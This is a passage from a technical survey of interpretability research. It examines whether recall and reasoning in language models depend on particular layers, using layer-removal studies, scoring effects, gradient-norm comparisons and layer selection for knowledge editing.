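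Self-repair can also make a bypassed layer look less important than it is. *Explorations of Self-Repair* attributes up to about 30% of self-repair, on average, to normalization, which scales up the remaining signal when a removal reduces the norm of the residual stream. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues, from a single true-or-false task, that apparent repair comes from couplings between components that existed before the intervention. On this account, zeroing, averaging and resampling are arbitrary points on one scale of intervention strength, so a removal experiment measures the effect at only one strength.

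Two checks help with these problems: testing whether the same removal leaves performance on another task intact, and fine-tuning the model afterwards so the remaining layers can adapt to their new inputs.

### Mathematics and trivia

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared mathematical reasoning with factual recall by zeroing one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. They tested four versions of each model: base, instruction-tuned, trained by reinforcement learning, and distilled from a stronger reasoning model. They measured reasoning on 1,000 problems from GSM8K and the 500 in MATH500, and recall on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which the models answered without supporting text.

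Removing certain critical layers cut accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. These were layer 23 in Qwen and mainly layers 15 and 18 in Llama, counting from 0. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. The critical layers for mathematics were the same in all four versions of each model and at every difficulty level, so Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines which layers are critical and later training doesn't change them.

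The finding that recall has no critical layers doesn't hold for a few early layers. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either one of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text. A model in that state can't answer trivia questions either, so the 10% to 30% range presumably excludes these layers.

Nepal and colleagues also removed attention and MLPs separately. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts contributed to the drop. In Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention did very little. Gradient profiles that cover only the attention projections, like those of Li, Li and Zhou, would therefore miss most of layer 18's importance.

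### Arithmetic inside the reasoning

The wrong answers suggest that these layers support calculation specifically, rather than planning the solution. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model must find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. The correct answer is 5. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly found that she reads 0.4 pages a minute and that it should divide 120 by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also planned the solution correctly, but wrote that 20/8 is 4 and that 480/60 is 96.

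Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested calculation on its own by giving models 200 short problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checking only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama greatly reduced accuracy, even though the model had no reasoning to write out. The drops matched those on GSM8K, so many failures on word problems probably come from bad arithmetic. Removing layer 23 in Qwen also made it lose track of parentheses when writing code, so that layer isn't specific to arithmetic. Summarizing news articles was much less sensitive to removals.

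The length of the answers could still exaggerate the contrast with trivia. Suppose each step of a solution has a 98% chance of being right after an ordinary layer is removed, but an 85% chance after layer 23 is removed. On a one-step question, the two removals differ by 13 percentage points. On an eight-step problem, where every step must be right, accuracy is 85% without the ordinary layer and 27% without layer 23. A layer whose removal mildly damages every kind of task could therefore look critical only in mathematics. The one-token arithmetic test rules this out as the whole explanation. But the scoring could also exaggerate the contrast, because Nepal and colleagues marked a trivia answer correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, whereas a mathematics answer had to end with the right number.

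Very long solutions are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed the layers of Qwen3-8B that seemed to change the residual stream least. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, declined gradually. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems, which can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, fell sharply after one layer was removed and was near zero once 10% were gone. A related model with one layer removed kept repeating a statement about divisibility by 17 and never reached an answer. Failures like this come from losing coherence over a long text, which is a different problem from miscalculating 20/8.

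Fine-tuning gives some evidence that removing layers does more damage than unfamiliar inputs alone would explain. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, and average accuracy on the short arithmetic problems fell from 72.5% to 29%. Training the cut-down models on answers from the originals raised it to only 51.1%. Accuracy would probably have recovered more if the remaining layers had only needed to adjust to the gap, though this was a small amount of training. A publicly released Llama model with half its layers removed was still poor at the same arithmetic after training on about 94 billion tokens.

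### Choosing an answer and producing one

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that the scoring method can change which layers look important. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. Only the first few layers mattered under likelihood scoring, which counts the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and late layers also substantially lowered scores.

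A model with layers removed can answer a multiple-choice question correctly under likelihood scoring but fail when it has to generate the answer. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.10, the three wrong options 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and some irrelevant word 0.30. Likelihood scoring counts this as correct because 0.10 is the highest of the four options. If the model generates the most probable token, it writes the irrelevant word.

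Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found this pattern in factual questions, although they removed half of a model's individual weights instead of whole layers. They began with questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both by picking from a list and by generating the answer. After the removal, the model could still pick the right answer but could no longer generate it for 12% of the English questions, 39% of the Swahili ones and 50% of the Bengali ones. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the model wrote "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", but the right first token still ranked third, so the removal had made the fact harder to produce without erasing it.

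The scoring problem weakens Song and colleagues' main conclusion, that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. They scored their knowledge and retrieval tests by likelihood, but scored their main reasoning test, GSM8K, by generated answers. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, removing early layers from Llama lowered its score by up to 30 percentage points, while removing later ones had almost no effect. On a key-value lookup task, removing early layers lowered the score by up to 80 points. Likelihood scoring tends to produce this pattern even on MMLU, so these results can't show that knowledge itself depends on shallow layers. HellaSwag and the lookup task are also not clean measures of factual recall.

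MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, allows a fairer comparison because Song and colleagues also scored it by likelihood. The drops from removing layers extended from the early layers into the middle ones, further than on HellaSwag, but the largest was only about 6 to 8 points. The tasks therefore seem to differ, but much less than the GSM8K results suggest.

Even on GSM8K, the critical layers weren't always deep. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they included layers 6, 23 and 35. In Llama-3.1-8B with chain-of-thought prompts, the largest drops, of 60 points or more, came from shallow and middle layers. Song and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention on a distilled version of Llama, replacing one layer's attention output matrix with the base model's. This caused losses of up to 6 points, again in the early and middle layers. Replacing the matrix avoids the problem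 of zeroing a layer, but it identifies the layers that distillation improved, which may not be the ones where the model reasons.

### The sixty-question study

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* tried to separate the two abilities more directly, using 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were linguistics puzzles, which require working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences. Others shared a fact with a recall question. For example, one recall question was "What is the capital of France?" The matching reasoning question stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in.

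The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, looked for components that behaved differently on recall and reasoning questions, and then disabled those components. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered each by about 2%. According to the abstract, the early and middle layers support recall and the deeper layers enable reasoning.

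A selective effect in both directions is the right kind of evidence, because general damage to the model would lower both scores. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five questions. If a model gets 80% right, chance variation in which 30 questions are chosen is enough to give a standard error of 7 percentage points. A 2% drop is less than one question, so the figures must be some kind of average, which the paper doesn't explain.

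The evidence that reasoning is deep is weaker than the evidence that reasoning and recall use separate components. Of the 28 layers, only 1, 2 and 18 consistently favored reasoning, and two of those are near the input. Fifteen layers, spread from layer 3 to layer 25, consistently favored recall. Layer 23, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics in the same model, is on neither list. Linguistics puzzles may need different layers from arithmetic, but this result doesn't independently confirm that reasoning is deep. The abstract mentions the Llama and Mistral families, but the researchers describe experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and list other models as future work.

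### Several routes to one fact

Recall may have no critical layer because a model can retrieve the same fact in more than one way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced which layers have to process a name before Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B can complete a sentence about it. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and worked in three steps:

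1. They froze the vectors at the name's tokens after a given layer and copied them into all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marks the end of the necessary processing. On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.
2. They searched for a small set of layers up to that point that was enough for the answer. The name's vector passed only through these layers, while the skipped layers received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model then answered "English", it had needed one of the skipped layers.
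3. They repeated the search without the upper limit from step 1, to look for other routes.

The first routes averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step. A third of Llama's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. In each model, the search without the limit found a different route about 80% of the time. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

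This could explain the flat TriviaQA profiles. If removing a layer breaks one route, another may still supply the answer, just as patching can miss two components that are each sufficient. Differences between facts can't fully explain the flat profile in Llama, where two-thirds of the first routes use every layer up to their endpoint. Removing one of those early layers should interrupt most of these routes, so other routes would have to supply the answers. Many layers may therefore contribute to recall even when the removal profile is flat.

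It is unclear how much ordinary recall uses the alternative routes. Hochman and colleagues say the routes may be leftovers from training that the model doesn't use unless someone intervenes. Where the routes end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier version of the correct name's vector instead of the Bill Gates activations, the alternatives in Llama ended at layer 18 instead of layer 14. The experiment also restricts processing only at the name's tokens, whereas bypassing a layer removes it at every token, including the last one, where the model produces the answer.

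Mathematics seems to depend more than other tasks on layers working in sequence. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) describes running the middle layers of Llama2-7B side by side on the same input and averaging their outputs, so that none could build on another's result. Performance declined gradually on every benchmark except the math benchmark GSM8K, where it fell much faster. Alternative routes through the network would be less useful for a calculation if each step needs the result of the one before.

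### Tasks on a continuum

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a continuum. The more a model has to transform information to reach an answer, the closer the task is to the reasoning end. By this definition, a short sum counts as reasoning, although a model might have memorized that 7 + 5 is 12. The critical layers in Llama and Qwen could therefore be involved in a kind of task that is partly recall.

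The researchers compared 16 models on 24 benchmarks, including models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured individual layers only in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, so there is still little evidence about the role of depth in larger current models. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct multiple-choice option from the model's state before it answered. On two knowledge tests, the classifiers became more accurate through the middle and late layers. On two reasoning tests, the classifiers for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common option, while those for Qwen rose above it from about layer 20.

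| Test | Type | Best accuracy above baseline in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 points |

BioMixQA and LogiQA differ much less than the two knowledge tests do, which fits a continuum better than two separate categories. A layer with a low score may still contribute to reasoning, since the model may need to write out several steps before there is an answer to read. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning* includes no ablation or patching and describes its results as associations.

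In the same study, the share of near-zero activations in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B varied between benchmarks. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt as a control, much of this variation disappeared and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. They measured activations at the last token, as in the sixty-question study, so differences in how questions end can look like differences between recall and reasoning.

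### Comparing the removal studies

| Study | Model | Test | Scoring | Layers that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Generated | 23 of 28 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500 | Generated | 15 and 18 of 32 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Both | TriviaQA | Generated | No clear peak |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Generated | Early and middle |
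| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | Generated | 6, 23 and 35 of 36 |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Likelihood | First few |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Generated | Middle and late too |

In all the studies, the first few layers are necessary for nearly everything, and the effect of removing layers peaks more sharply for mathematics than for recall. Where it peaks depends on the model. Nepal and colleagues used the same method and mathematics problems on two models, and the main drop came near the end of Qwen-2.5-7B but around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. Only the Qwen result fits the claim that reasoning is in the deeper layers. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) compares fast and deliberate answers from 15 models and reports lower layers for knowledge and higher ones for reasoning, so there may be an average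 tendency that some models don't follow.

Differences in scoring explain the conflict within the MMLU results, where the model and the questions stay the same. They may also help explain why generated MMLU answers depend on middle and late layers while generated TriviaQA answers show no clear peak across layers. Nepal and colleagues marked trivia answers leniently, so a model could lose some control over its output and still be marked correct.

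The early endpoints that Hochman and colleagues found are compatible with the BERT search, which placed most knowledge neurons in the top layers. Hochman and colleagues traced how the model processes the name, but the BERT search scored only neurons at the blank, so it left that processing out.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the late layers of Llama-3.1-70B mainly refine the prediction of the next token. On a few GSM8K problems, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations of later layers or on later tokens, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They also found no sign that the model used deeper layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that combine more facts. A late layer can therefore matter to an answer because it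 helps select the next word, whether the model recalled that word or worked it out.

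## Tests of whether larger gradients mark more important layers

Some researchers treat the size of a layer's gradient as a direct measure of its importance. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) classes layers with a gradient norm above a threshold as important and the rest as redundant. It argues that high gradient norms suggest large weight updates and may carry more information about the task. *GRASS* (2026), another fine-tuning method that uses gradient norms, treats the norm only as a way to rank layers by their short-term effect on training, not as an absolute measure of importance.

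Two studies from 2026, one of toy models and the other of pretrained models, compared gradient size with the effect of removing parts of the model. In both, ranking the parts by gradient size and by removal effect gave only partly matching results, and the agreement depended on the task and on how much the researchers removed at once.

### Models that reverse and sort sequences

In the toy study, the researcher trained four-layer transformers either to reverse a sequence or to sort one. The researcher ranked each model's 20 components by gradient norm and by the damage from removing each one alone, and repeated this for up to 10 random starting points. The rank correlation was 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, and in one run it was −0.18.

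The −0.18 is about what one would expect if gradients carried no information in that run, because two unrelated rankings of 20 components typically have a correlation of about 0.23 in either direction. The average of ten such correlations would typically be only about 0.07 from zero, so the 0.27 probably reflects weak but real agreement.

Compared with removing components one at a time, gradients overrated components in layer 1 and underrated those in layer 3. Removing the underrated, low-gradient components lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on inputs unlike the training data. This is weaker evidence against gradients than the size of the drop suggests, because the drop varied a lot between runs (±22.8 points) and came from the reversal task, where the two rankings agreed better.

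On sorting, removing the overrated, high-gradient components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the low-gradient ones. So the high-gradient group was more important even though sorting had the worse rank correlation, a result that did not show up when components were removed one at a time.

### Removing components together

This can happen when one component can make up for the loss of another. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a score is above zero. Components A and B each add 1 to the score and the rest of the model subtracts 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The loss in the table is based on the probability of the right answer, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score.

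| Removed | Score | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | Right | 0.20 |
| A or B alone | 0.5 | Right | 0.47 |
| Both | −0.5 | Wrong | 0.97 |

Removing either component alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both makes the model fail. The gradient of the score with respect to each component's output is 1, so both count as important by that measure. When gradients and single removals disagree, therefore, the removals may be what misleads. But gradients can't reveal the redundancy either, because a component with no backup could also have a gradient of 1.

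The toy study reports that removing high-gradient components together causes 14 times more damage than the individual results predict. This figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop. It should instead divide by the sum of the single drops, because removing $n$ components that acted independently would cause $n$ times the average drop. The corrected ratio is $14/n$, or 4.7 for three components, 2.8 for five and 1.4 for ten. In the two-component example, the joint rise in loss is 2.8 times the average single rise but only 1.4 times the sum. The 14-fold figure therefore exaggerates the redundancy by a factor of $n$.

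Removing one component at a time can also make components look too important. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers two components that can be removed together without changing the output, but not separately. For example, one might add 2 to a number in the residual stream while the other subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the number unchanged, but removing only one shifts it and may change the output. The paper therefore sets a stricter standard for a list of important components. The model should still produce its output when any combination of the components not on the list is wholly or partly removed. To test this, the researchers draw some combinations at random and use gradients to search for others that damage the output as much as possible.

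A complete test would remove every combination of components. Arora and colleagues point out that this takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ components, or about a million for the 20 components of a toy model and 4.3 billion for the layers of a 32-layer model. Their method instead learns a ranking by removing randomly chosen numbers of components. They prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the learned scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can adjust each score to account for what happens when other components are missing, which may be why the method outperformed integrated gradients on the benchmark described earlier.

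### Tangent, chord and jump

Abbes and colleagues argue that the three meanings of importance introduced earlier are different properties of a layer, so we shouldn't expect gradients, fine-tuning updates and removals to agree. For a layer $\ell$ with pretrained weights $\theta_\ell^0$ and a task with loss $L$, the three scores are

$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\big\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(\theta^0; x)\big\|, \qquad U_\ell = \big\|\theta_\ell^\star - \theta_\ell^0\big\|_F, \qquad R_\ell = L(\theta^0 \setminus \ell) - L(\theta^0).$$

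$G_\ell$ is the average gradient norm over the task's examples. Abbes and colleagues call it a tangent because it gives the slope of the loss at the pretrained weights. $U_\ell$ is a chord, a straight line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_\ell^\star$. $R_\ell$ measures the effect of bypassing the layer, which is a jump to a distant point.

The three scores can differ because of curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For a layer with a single weight $w$, gradient $g$ and positive curvature $H$, a quadratic approximation of the loss gives

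$$U \approx \frac{|g|}{H}, \qquad R \approx -g\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}H w^2 .$$

High curvature makes the update smaller, because fine-tuning reaches the bottom of the curve after a short distance. It also means that removal raises the loss more. The table applies the formulas to two layers that each have a weight of 2.

| Layer | Gradient | Curvature | Update size | Rise in loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
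| Early | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Late | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The early layer has the larger gradient and the larger removal effect, but the late layer changes more during fine-tuning. In a real model, the approximation of the removal effect is rough because removing a layer is such a large change.

A gradient norm also leaves out direction. It measures how fast the loss changes in the steepest direction, but removing a layer moves its weights towards zero, which may be a different direction. If a layer has weights (4, −3) and gradient (3, 4), the gradient norm is 5. But the dot product of the weights and gradient is $12 - 12 = 0$, so to first order, shrinking the weights has no effect on the loss.

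### Results in pretrained transformers

Abbes and colleagues computed these scores on ten tasks, including mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), programming and reading comprehension. The transformers they tested came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They measured update size mainly with LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each selected weight matrix.

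Averaged across the transformers, gradient size had a rank correlation of +0.47 with removal effect and −0.66 with update size. Based on the squared correlations, gradient rank accounts for 22% of the variation in removal-effect rank and 44% of the variation in update-size rank. Within these models, layers with larger gradients tended to change less, which contradicts the argument that high gradient norms suggest large weight updates.

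The positive correlation between gradient size and removal effect could arise because both change with depth. Suppose each has a correlation of −0.7 with depth and they are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would then be about $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, close to the observed value. Numbering the layers backwards from the output might predict removal effect about as well as gradient size does.

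The results for activation norm, the size of a layer's activations, are consistent with this. It correlated at +0.84 with update size and −0.35 with removal effect, the opposite pattern to gradients. In Pre-LN models, activations tend to grow with depth and gradients tend to shrink, so the two scores would show opposite patterns even if they reflected only a layer's depth. Abbes and colleagues suggest instead that scores computed on the pretrained model tend to correlate with removal effect, while scores that draw on fine-tuning tend to correlate with update size. But activation norm, which they list among the scores that need no training, correlates with update size. Comparing each layer with its neighbours, or subtracting a smooth trend from both profiles, would show whether gradients provide any information beyond depth.

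In the smaller transformers, layers with larger updates tended to have smaller removal effects. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.23 to −0.74 in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It was −0.06 in Qwen3-14B, +0.07 in Qwen3-32B and +0.01 in Llama-3.1-70B. Abbes and colleagues group Qwen3-14B with the models that have negative correlations, though −0.06 is practically zero. When they fine-tuned all of Qwen3-14B's weights instead of using LoRA, the correlation was −0.23.

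The negative correlation extends beyond layer 0, which on average accounted for 62% of the total removal effect across all layers. Leaving out layer 0 only changed the average correlation for models with up to 14 billion parameters from −0.39 to −0.35. The negative correlation is less consistent when attention and MLPs are scored separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for MLPs, but in Qwen3-8B it was −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for MLPs.

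Abbes and colleagues attribute the near-zero correlations in the largest models to a shift in which layers fine-tuning changes most. In Qwen3-32B, these included layers near both the input (4 to 6) and the output (60 to 63). Removing early layers still had the largest effect, so the profiles of fine-tuning changes and removal effects partly overlapped. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because its largest updates were typically in layers 64 to 79. Flatter profiles could also bring a rank correlation closer to zero, since small differences would then determine the ranking.

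The relationship also depends on the architecture. In four Mamba models, which pass information between tokens through a running state instead of attention, removal effect and update size correlated at +0.22 to +0.28.

### Comparing the toy and pretrained results

In both studies, gradients are larger in the early layers, but the effects of removing layers differ. In the pretrained models, large gradients tend to coincide with large removal effects, which are also concentrated near the input. In the toy models, removing early layers has less effect than their gradients would suggest.

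Part of that difference probably comes from what the researchers removed. The toy study removed one component at a time, leaving any backups in place. Abbes and colleagues bypassed whole layers, which removes a component and any backups in the same layer. On sorting, the high-gradient components did matter when the researcher removed them together, so scoring whole layers might have made the toy results agree more closely with the gradients.

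Pretrained models also depend on their first layer, layer 0, because it prepares the representations that every later layer builds on, for all kinds of text. In the four-layer toy models that sort, the answer may depend more on a few late components that do the final step of the computation.

The third difference is that the toy study reported damage as a fall in accuracy, while Abbes and colleagues measured loss. In the two-component example, removing A leaves accuracy unchanged but more than doubles the loss, so only a ranking by loss would distinguish A from a component that does nothing.

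Because of these differences, the correlation of 0.47 in pretrained models can't be compared directly with the toy study's 0.27 and 0.72. An experiment on one pretrained model could separate the effects of the differences by removing single components, groups of components and whole layers, and recording both loss and accuracy each time.

### Training the layers with the largest gradients

If larger gradients marked the layers that matter more for learning a task, training only the layers with the largest gradients should work better than training only those with the smallest. Abbes and colleagues tested this by training six layers at a time in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

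| Model | Six largest gradients | Six smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 51.3% |

Training the high-gradient layers gave slightly worse results in one model and somewhat better results in the other. On a broader set of seven tasks, scored mostly by how well the model predicted the text, training the high-gradient layers gave the better result on five tasks for Qwen and four for Llama. When the researchers ranked the layers at random, training the top six beat training the bottom six on four tasks in each model. Seven coin flips would give five or more heads 23% of the time, so these counts are no evidence of a reliable advantage.

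The sizes of the gains are a little more favourable. On the tasks scored by text prediction, training the high-gradient layers gave an average perplexity 1.6 points lower for Qwen and 1.3 points lower for Llama. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.) With so few tasks, one or two can heavily affect these averages. Ranking layers by removal effect didn't work consistently either. The top-ranked layers did 6.9 percentage points worse than the bottom-ranked ones on Qwen's multiple-choice questions and 3.8 points better on Llama's.

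### Gradient profiles for different tasks

The gradient profiles changed little from task to task, which is the most relevant result for locating abilities. Abbes and colleagues compared each model's profiles on every pair of tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape. For each model, the table gives the lowest similarity between any two tasks and layer 0's share of the total removal effect.

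| Model | Gradients | Removal effects | Layer 0's share of removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.980 | 0.999 | 89% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.959 | 1.000 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.977 | 0.923 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.949 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.950 | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.977 | 0.952 | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.989 | 0.800 | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.977 | 0.928 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.962 | 0.967 | 54% |

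In every model, the gradient profiles for GSM8K and MMLU have a similarity of at least 0.959. We might expect them to differ more if mathematics and general knowledge depended on different layers and gradient size tracked that dependence. Li and colleagues had also found that a model's profiles kept almost the same shape on every dataset. Abbes and colleagues attribute the near-flat profiles to the mixture of activations a model acquires from its training data, which they distinguish from sensitivity to a particular task.

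However, a cosine near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because gradient norms are always positive. Two profiles of unrelated random numbers between 1 and 2 have a similarity of about 0.96. Cosine similarity can also miss a peak that moves. Suppose a 32-layer model has a gradient norm of 1 in every layer, except for a norm of 2 in layer 10 on recall questions and in layer 20 on reasoning questions. The similarity is

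$$\frac{30 \times 1 + 2 + 2}{31 + 4} = \frac{34}{35} = 0.97,$$

which is within the range for real models, even though the peak has moved by ten layers. Subtracting each profile's mean before comparing them gives a correlation of −0.03, which does show that the peaks don't coincide.

Removal profiles have the same problem, and in three of the nine models they are even more similar across tasks than gradient profiles. One reason is that removing layer 0 has such a large effect, which in Llama-3.1-8B is 54% of the total across layers. If the rest were spread evenly over the other 31 layers, layer 0 would contribute 98% of the profile's squared length, so differences in the other layers would barely change the cosine. Nepal and colleagues found two layers in the same model that were critical for mathematics but not for trivia. They scored generated answers instead of loss, which may explain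 part of the contrast, but a similarity of 0.967 doesn't rule out task-specific layers.

The cosines show that most of a gradient profile is common to all the tasks. Any difference between recall and reasoning would have to be in the small remainder left after subtracting the model's average profile over many tasks. Researchers could check whether that remainder is stable across samples of questions, and whether it predicts which layer removals harm one kind of task more than the other.

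### Earlier checks on gradient scores

Before researchers compared layer rankings, they developed ways to check gradient scores for the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image. One was to list properties that any good score should have. Besides completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the total change in the output, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* considers two that are relevant here:

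- **Sensitivity.** If changing one input from its baseline changes the output, that input must get a score other than zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores.

Integrated gradients satisfy all three requirements. Plain gradients with respect to inputs satisfy implementation invariance but fail sensitivity because of saturation. Weight-gradient norms fail the equivalent of implementation invariance for layers, because rescaling a value matrix and its output matrix by inverse factors changes the norms without changing the function.

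Meeting such requirements doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the effect of an intervention. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the case for integrated gradients is stronger because several sets of axioms lead to it, but each derivation fixes the type of score and the path in advance. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores). The theorem shows that these methods, which include integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near a given input.

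Another check was to randomize the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a method for explaining what a network has learned should give different results once the learned weights are gone. They tested saliency maps, which give each pixel a score, on image classifiers. They replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks had to memorize.

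Plain gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did a combined method that uses it. Their maps barely changed when the weights were randomized. Abbes and colleagues cite the study as showing that gradient maps barely change under randomization, but that was true only of some modified methods.

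Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of the object after several blocks of the network had random weights, because both methods multiply by the input. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed fairly high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but dropped to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. Someone who looked only at the size of the scores could have concluded that the maps still reflected what the network had learned.

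Later work found that the test's results depend on the setup. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that even guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because randomization preserves the scale of the activations and some structure from the input.

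Researchers have since used random models as a control for language models too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. It scored how well a language model could use a description of each feature to identify the text that activates it. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to those for a separate control. This test didn't involve gradients, but it shows that a measure can give plausible results on a transformer that has learned nothing.

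Researchers could easily apply the same control to layer profiles by computing the gradient norms of a trained model and a randomly initialized copy on the same recall and reasoning questions. If a slope appears in both, it would come from the architecture, as it does in untrained Pre-LN models. Training would explain a peak that appears only in the trained model, but researchers would still need to compare tasks and then run a removal experiment to connect that peak to recall or reasoning.

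## Choosing layers to edit or fine-tune by their gradients

Researchers use gradient scores to choose which layers to change when correcting single facts, fine-tuning, or removing unwanted knowledge. Where they have compared the chosen layers with random ones, using gradients usually helped somewhat. This is only weak evidence that an ability is located in the chosen layers, because changing a layer can alter an answer that the layer had no part in producing.

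### One layer for every edit

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to one question, and ideally to rewordings of it, while leaving other answers alone. A widely used method, ROME, changes the second MLP matrix $W$ in one layer. Let $k$ be the MLP's long middle vector at the last token of the subject's name, and let $v$ be an output that would lead the model to the new answer. A simplified form of the edit is

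$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

The new matrix maps $k$ to exactly $v$ and gives the same output as before for any vector orthogonal to $k$. ROME also uses statistics from other text to limit side effects. The formula works for any $W$, so the editor still has to choose a layer.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, first tried editing every layer for every fact, using R-ROME, a variant of ROME. They found that one fixed layer often did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, editing the best layer for each question gave 100% accuracy on the new answers in ZSRE, a set of short factual questions, while editing the best fixed layer gave 99.9%. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographies, where the figures were 89.0% and 82.6%.

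Trying every layer is slow, so they proposed Layer Gradient Analysis, which estimates the best fixed layer without making any edits:

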